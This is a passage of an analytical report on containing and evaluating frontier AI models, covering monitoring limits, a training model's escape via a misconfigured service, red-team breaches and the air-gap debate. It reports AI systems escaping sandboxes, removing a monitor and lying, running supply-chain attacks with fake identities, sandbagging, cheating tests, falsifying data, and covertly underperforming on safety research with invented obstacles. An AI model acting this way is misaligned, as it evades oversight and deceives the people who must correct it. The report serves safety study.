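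This is roughly the misbehaviour detector that Guillotine includes but does not design. Running the light check all the time and the heavier ones only when needed saves resources. But the investigators may never see a case that the first detectors miss.

OpenAI set two time limits of 30 minutes:

- It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings up worrying activity.
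- If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second limit, set in August, makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test. On 27 June, staff knew about the agents' message board but let the test continue, even though they did not understand the board's significance.

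Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and detection may take some time before that. An hour would have been short enough to interrupt the July attack, in which the agents took 13 hours to go from their first foothold at Hugging Face to controlling several groups of machines. But it is much too long to stop a single harmful message, which only the barriers can prevent.

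OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it applied the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. By November it was also monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. According to the August post, monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. On that estimate, monitoring a test that runs a model on 1,000 processors would take the equivalent of about 200 more.

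Monitoring works best when a model states in its reasoning what it is really doing, including any intention to cheat. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and says it evaluates models for it during training and before deployment. The July agents were very open about what they were doing, but later models may not be. The Vanguard USA mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it.

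### The lapse of 20 September

On 20 September, a research model in training got out of the offline environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* gives the fullest account. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model tried to open search engines directly and failed. It then discovered that a misconfigured network service gave it limited internet access, which it used to question a public chatbot.

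The direct harm seems to have been slight. A gap in the stored web led agents to look for ways around their restrictions, as a missing file had in May. The lapse did not strictly break the August rule about compromised components, because nobody had compromised the misconfigured service. But it showed that one mistake could still open a way out, which OpenAI had wanted the rule to prevent.

The monitoring system detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued until someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI classed this as a likely violation of a critical boundary, the run lasted at least an hour longer than the company's August limits allowed.

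A few days earlier, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had discussed the July breach on a podcast. OpenAI had not been monitoring the written reasoning of the models involved. He said that with such monitoring, "it would have just immediately shut it down" (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*). The September lapse suggests he was too confident, because the system detected the problem quickly but did not stop the run.

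OpenAI then blocked the route in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it strengthened the barriers and reviewed its monitoring and automatic stops. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the lapse.

### Agents against OpenAI's own barriers

OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment to find remaining weaknesses before a model in training did. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents' goals were to reach an outside server, cross an internal security boundary, or pass information between environments that OpenAI wanted to keep separate.

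The agents attacked isolated copies of the infrastructure, and OpenAI gave them its code and configuration details. This made the exercise harsher than an ordinary training run, in which a model would first have to discover those details. Using copies also protected the real systems, but the exercise could miss flaws that the copies didn't reproduce. The September lapse came from a configuration error, and configuration can easily differ between a copy and the original.

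After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but it kept some for metrics (measuring how runs perform), logging (recording events) and authentication (checking who may use a system). OpenAI's agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", and the vulnerabilities gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This is the most important finding for the air-gap dispute because it shows that the weaknesses extended beyond the package service that let the agents out in July.

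The agents also combined flaws to escape from virtual machines, and found ways to communicate between machines that OpenAI had isolated. OpenAI patched the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, informed vendors and contributed fixes to open-source software. It also added checks for models that try to coordinate in secret.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's overall conclusion that the agents found no easy way to get online "while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is weaker than saying that they found no route. The claim would still hold if they had found a difficult route, or an easy one that set off an alarm. TechCentral.ie reports a stronger claim from OpenAI, that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past security. Even if this is true, detection helps only if the run then stops, which did not happen promptly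 on 20 September.

Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. The decline is encouraging, but it could mean either that few weaknesses remain or that these models have found most of the ones they can. OpenAI expects more capable models to discover flaws that are unknown today.

### From red-teaming to a safety case

OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made it part of its safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Here, OpenAI has to decide whether a training run or an evaluation is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers in other industries, such as nuclear power, write similar documents before operating a plant.

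Such a case might claim that a model of a given ability will not get unauthorised internet access for long enough to do serious harm. That claim depends on several others, which need different evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| The barriers stop almost every attempt | Red-team agents at least as capable as the model fail to get out | A misconfigured service let the model out |
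| The monitors notice any attempt that succeeds | The share of red-team attempts that the monitors flagged | They flagged it in under 15 minutes |
| Someone or something stops the run in time | Stopping times in drills and real incidents | The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours |

Red-teaming has to be in proportion to the work it is supposed to cover. If, for example, 1,000 independent escape attempts all fail, the chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If 10,000 agents each tried to escape once with a 0.3% chance of success, about 30 would get out. The real uncertainty is larger because agents that run on the same model tend to overlook the same flaws, so their attempts are not independent.

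Containing a model during training is harder than containing a finished model during a test, because the model improves during the run. Early evidence that the barriers work applies to a weaker model than the one they must contain at the end. Continuous red-teaming helps as long as the attacking agents remain better at hacking than the model in training. When OpenAI trains its best hacking model yet, it may have no attacking agent that good. It could pause training at intervals and have the new model attack a copy of its own environment.

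OpenAI says its barriers matter most in this early phase, because it cannot yet rely on a new model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or the foundation.

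Nearly all the evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. Diario TI points out that the company's October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is not an independent audit. Public records confirm some of it. The red-teaming uncovered a serious flaw in a widely used compression library, whose maintainers published corrected versions on 21 October. The makers of Node.js, software that uses the library, rated the flaw as highly severe and credited OpenAI's researchers with reporting it. This is good evidence that the agents can find real flaws, but it does not establish how well the repaired environment contains a model. The day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood Research said they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system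 in pilot review*.

### The argument for unplugging the cable

Security practitioners had called for stricter isolation in July. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that a sandbox was no longer enough: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." He reasoned that agents will look for a flaw in each layer to get to the next one. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation such as an air gap. He saw this as part of the responsibility of building models that are good at hacking.

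Both men work for companies that sell security services, and they spoke four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Since then the evidence has strengthened their case. In September a model got out through a misconfigured service, and the red-teaming found weaknesses in nearly all the links OpenAI had decided to keep. Removing a link also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching can't do.

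OpenAI says complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie. This is probably true of OpenAI's current systems, but it is less convincing as a general claim because an operator can store logs and check passwords on machines inside the isolated network. The SL5 Task Force is planning a disconnected network for both training and research, though it expects developers to need years to prepare.

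### Moving the researchers to Iowa

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that disconnection would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres. He also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. The argument about moving staff is strongest for a single isolated building. With a private network that joins a data centre to city offices, as the SL5 draft proposes, most staff would not have to move. But the network's long-distance links would need protection against state attackers, and a model that got into the office network would be closer to computers that people carry in and out.

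If OpenAI disconnects its models, they cannot carry out another attack like the one on Hugging Face, whatever its competitors do. But disconnecting them does nothing about competitors' models, and OpenAI may fall behind companies that work faster. Adler's doubt about acting alone is therefore more a reason for a rule that applies to every developer than a reason to stay connected. The doubt has also become less pressing, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced restrictions on live internet access within two weeks of each other.

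The unnamed OpenAI engineer who described how many tools and researchers training involves was also replying to critics. InfoCom reports that almost every post he wrote attracted five to ten comments telling OpenAI simply to disconnect its models from the internet. He took this as a sign of how little the public understands the conditions in which laboratories train and evaluate models. He is right that disconnecting them isn't simple, because someone has to find a substitute for every tool that depends on an outside service. But much of what the commenters wanted turned out to be possible. In October, a month after he wrote, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without live internet access.

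People who have developed software on air-gapped networks say that the work is annoying but feasible. They recommend starting before the danger is acute, when a company can still let staff work from home for a while or try out secure offices near where they live. If the company waits for an emergency, its security team will have no time for such experiments and will just forbid working from home. The developers also concede that an air gap now means giving up more than it used to, because programmers increasingly depend on AI tools from outside companies, and each vendor would have to install its product inside the network. AI companies can partly make up for this by running their own models there. These accounts are based on personal experience, mostly in settings where the purpose was to protect secrets, and they do not establish how much an air gap would slow frontier research.

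### Signals between separated machines

Noam Brown objected that an air gap might not be enough. He said on the podcast that two disconnected computers side by side can still exchange signals through heat. Dellinger traces this to a 2015 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which sent 1 to 8 bits an hour between computers no more than 40 centimetres apart. Both computers were already infected with malicious software.

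At 8 bits an hour, a ten-character password would take ten hours to send, and a terabyte of weights would take more than 100 million years. The receiving computer would also have to be next to the model's hardware, connected to the outside world and already under an attacker's control. Controlling entry and requiring a minimum distance between machines would address this risk at fairly low cost. Dellinger accepts that advanced models might improve on the technique, but thinks OpenAI should first make sure it has basic safeguards such as monitoring.

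Brown's point is more important within a facility, where thousands of machines are close together. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate between isolated machines, and cutting the cluster off from the internet would not have prevented that. The container papers had already warned that an air gap does not isolate the computers inside it from each other. Brown argued more broadly that developers should not depend on one technique, since any technique can fail. That is a reason to add monitoring and internal barriers to an air gap, but not a reason to keep a link to the internet.

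### Disagreements about cost and about safety

Much of this dispute is about whether disconnection is practical. Adler and the engineer, as reported, say it would be slow, expensive and inconvenient, but they do not claim that a connected cluster is as hard to escape from as a disconnected one. People who have worked on disconnected systems think the inconvenience is bearable. A developer could settle much of this by running a test such as ExploitGym on a small disconnected cluster and measuring how much longer it takes and how often an agent fails because something is missing.

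The practitioners also had testing in mind, where disconnection is easier than in training. But a disconnected test cluster would not have prevented the September lapse or the first escapes in May, all of which happened during training. Reinforcement learning poses much the same danger to the outside world as a hacking test, because in both a model runs code and is rewarded for finding a way to succeed. Training therefore needs containment just as much as testing does, even though it is harder to disconnect.

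The disagreement about safety is narrower, since Sidhu's view that an air gap is necessary is compatible with Brown's doubt that it is sufficient. OpenAI and its critics disagree more directly about whether patched links and fast monitoring can replace an air gap. On the evidence so far, they cannot, at least for models with strong hacking abilities, because the links had weaknesses and the one known lapse in the new environment lasted longer than the time limit for stopping it.

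Safety is also part of OpenAI's reason for keeping some links. If monitoring depends on an outside connection, cutting it could delay staff in learning of a problem. An operator could avoid this by staffing the site around the clock, or by installing a one-way alarm line that can carry only a few fixed signals. Constant staffing would be expensive, and the model could use even a simple alarm line to signal to the outside if it learned to set off the alarm on purpose.

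## Whether behaviour in an isolated test predicts behaviour after release

Even if every barrier around a test holds and the records are accurate, the tester still has to judge from the results how the model will behave after release. Isolation can make this harder because it makes the test less like the conditions in which people will use the model.

### What isolated tests have found

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK's AISI tested it for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. This behaviour had already been seen in real incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that could not harm anyone, because Astra's commands never ran on a real system. A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate everything around Astra, including plausible replies to its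 commands, so Astra had nothing to break out of.

GPT-6 Astra's task was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI switched off the model's classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

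OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published almost four weeks earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's tests. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. The two documents may cover different sets of runs. Either way, the thirtyfold drop shows that the result depended heavily on the instructions, and many users will not think to rule out internet access.

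In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The tests therefore affected a commercially important decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was right or exactly what standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although its own assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have considered it milder this time.

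### One success and many clean runs

A single genuine success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it will not takes much more evidence. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because the models might do better with more computing power, better tools or human help.

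Testers have to check that a success is genuine. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the network they beat was somewhat easier than planned.

Failure is weaker evidence than success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model did so and the monitors did not detect it.

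To find out whether a model will do something dangerous, testers have to estimate how often it happens. Suppose a model completes 10,000 runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

A model that completes 10,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this limit well for any large test, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If users then give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

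| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Small tests can miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

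The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble those in actual use. Repeating one prompt 10,000 times reveals very little about how a model will respond to a different one. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI says this is limited evidence about other tasks. However many runs are clean, a tester also needs good reason to believe that the test resembles real use before concluding that a model will not do something.

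### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers usually measure this by looking for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of responses with such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that evaluation awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, so a good result might partly reflect that awareness.

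The latest rates are higher, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. In Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples contained signs of evaluation awareness, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, 50.6% did. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

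Suppose the model mentions the possibility of a test in half of the 10,000 clean runs in the example. If the tester discards those runs, 5,000 remain and the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 600 failures a day. If the model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, the tester doesn't know how many more runs to discard.

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by building tests from real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' sessions with a coding agent, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. After OpenAI removed the cases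 in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

This is good evidence that the improvement does not depend only on suspicions Astra states. But Astra may have noticed things without saying so, and its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it noticed than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information. Just telling Astra that a monitor would read the reasoning could make it write disproportionately less.

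Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulated trials, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger to real targets. But Claude Mythos 5 had treated real companies' systems as simulated, so a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake is still dangerous if it often mistakes real systems for fake ones.

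More realistic tests would help, and evaluators have already built coding tasks that several models could barely distinguish from real use. But a sealed environment contains many clues that it is a test. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite initial countermeasures. Testers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, a method that would not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning.

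### A stored web and a simulated company

A stored copy of the web, such as the one OpenAI uses, does not react to what the model does, whereas on the live internet people answer messages and security staff respond to attacks. During AISI's live tests in July, a project maintainer refused an agent's code, and later agents reused accounts left behind by an earlier one. A test using only stored pages would have shown neither event. A disconnected test may therefore miss harm that depends on deceiving someone, or exaggerate harm that a real person would have prevented.

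Zero Energy was carefully built but still differed from a real organisation's network in many ways. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team and no real users. It did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly on the simulated machines. Most of these differences probably made the attack easier. But the network also lacked the old, neglected equipment that accumulates in real organisations and often helps attackers. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

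Gaps in a stored copy of the web can also lead a model to misbehave, as OpenAI's lapse of 20 September showed. With a working search engine, the same model might have caused no trouble, or it might have found another obstacle to get around.

Testers can simulate some of what a stored copy of the web lacks. OpenAI gave models a browser that had no internet connection but could open a fake message board, where supposed agents encouraged misconduct such as disclosing private information. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in 84% and followed them in 52%. Simulation also lets testers repeat situations that are too risky to create on the live internet.

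Testers should then check how realistic the simulation is. For its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI showed a model the original session alongside Astra's simulated version and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is a fairly good result for everyday coding. The same check would be much harder to run on a simulated attack against a stranger's software, because there are few real cases to compare it with and nobody should create more.

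### Many users, new tools and later changes

Release gives people many more opportunities to make a model misbehave. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, placed malicious instructions in material that Astra would read during its work. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate against Astra was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers on the internet can make more than 15 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.5% over 15 attempts and 63% over 1,000.

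Some behaviour also requires more than one agent. The July attack on Hugging Face depended on agents sharing what they had found, so testing one agent at a time could not have revealed it. OpenAI has begun to measure how agents respond to one another, but its published tests for Astra do not cover a kind of contact it had already noticed internally, between agents working for the same user in the same coding session.

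A developer can also put the same model into a new product. On 29 September, 26 days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs continuously encounters far more situations than one that stops after a single task, so tests of the earlier products may predict its behaviour poorly.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can also change the model. AISI examined openly available biological models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard worked on the original models but might not survive fine-tuning (further training by someone else). Good test results for the original are therefore weak evidence of how altered copies will behave, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

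Astra's underperformance on safety research, for example, appeared only in use. AISI's pre-release tests had found no unprompted sabotage of such research. OpenAI's researchers later noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of the sessions, the monitors did not flag this as misalignment, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

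Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought Astra more likely considered the tasks questionable and did not want to refuse openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which seems consistent with his explanation. Even if he is right, the sabotage tests did not detect a behaviour that could slow safety research.

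Developers can repeat their tests whenever they add a tool, launch a product or retrain a model, and they can test many agents together. An isolated facility is well suited to testing large groups of agents, which may be too dangerous to study anywhere else. But testers can only try the combinations they think of. AISI used past incidents to design its supply-chain test, and it describes the problem of finding failures not seen in earlier models as "an urgent and open technical question".

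### Harm before release

A model can do harm before anyone runs a pre-release test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the two incidents OpenAI disclosed within a week in July both involved versions of models that the public could not use. OpenAI never intended to release the main research model in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

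Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, also carries less visible risks. Models now write much of the code at AI companies and help to develop and monitor their successors. A model that biased an experiment or hid an inconvenient result could make the next model appear safer than it was. If developers used the earlier model to help test its successor, it could also distort the evidence for release.

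The law gives outsiders little information about these risks. Transformer reports that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to submit assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These assessments are not public, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thought the Hugging Face breach would probably not count as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

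Earlier testing would reduce the problem. OpenAI now requires models based on Astra to pass alignment evaluations before they become broadly available to its staff as coding agents, and it restricts their use for an initial period. It could also test saved versions of a model at intervals during training, so that dangerous new behaviour would go unnoticed for less time. But a test of a finished model cannot prevent harm that the model does during training, when outsiders depend on the barriers and monitoring around the training run for protection.

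### What staged release and monitoring add

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and expands access only if the results are good. Suppose the true failure rate in the earlier example is 3 in 10,000. If the developer allows 1% of the expected use, or 10,000 tasks a day, it should expect about three failures a day instead of 300. A week of use would probably produce about 21 failures, enough to reveal the problem if someone notices them. The evidence would also come from real tasks, although the first users may not be typical. For example, a company with its own security team will probably use a model more carefully than the general public.

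OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for misalignment, which makes those failures easier to find. It can compare the failure rates it observes with the rates it predicted from replayed tasks, and investigate if the real rates are higher. The monitors will miss some failures. If there were 300 a day and the monitors caught 90% of them, they would still miss 30 a day. OpenAI warns that if models keep getting harder to monitor, it may soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It expects highly destructive actions to remain easier to detect, because a monitor can often recognise them without reading the model's reasoning.

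These measures work best when the first failures are minor and the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights it has published. If the first failure disables a hospital's network, detecting it will help other hospitals more than the one already harmed. When testing shows that a model can do harm this severe, the developer should restrict access to that ability from the start, no matter how many runs the model has completed without misbehaving.
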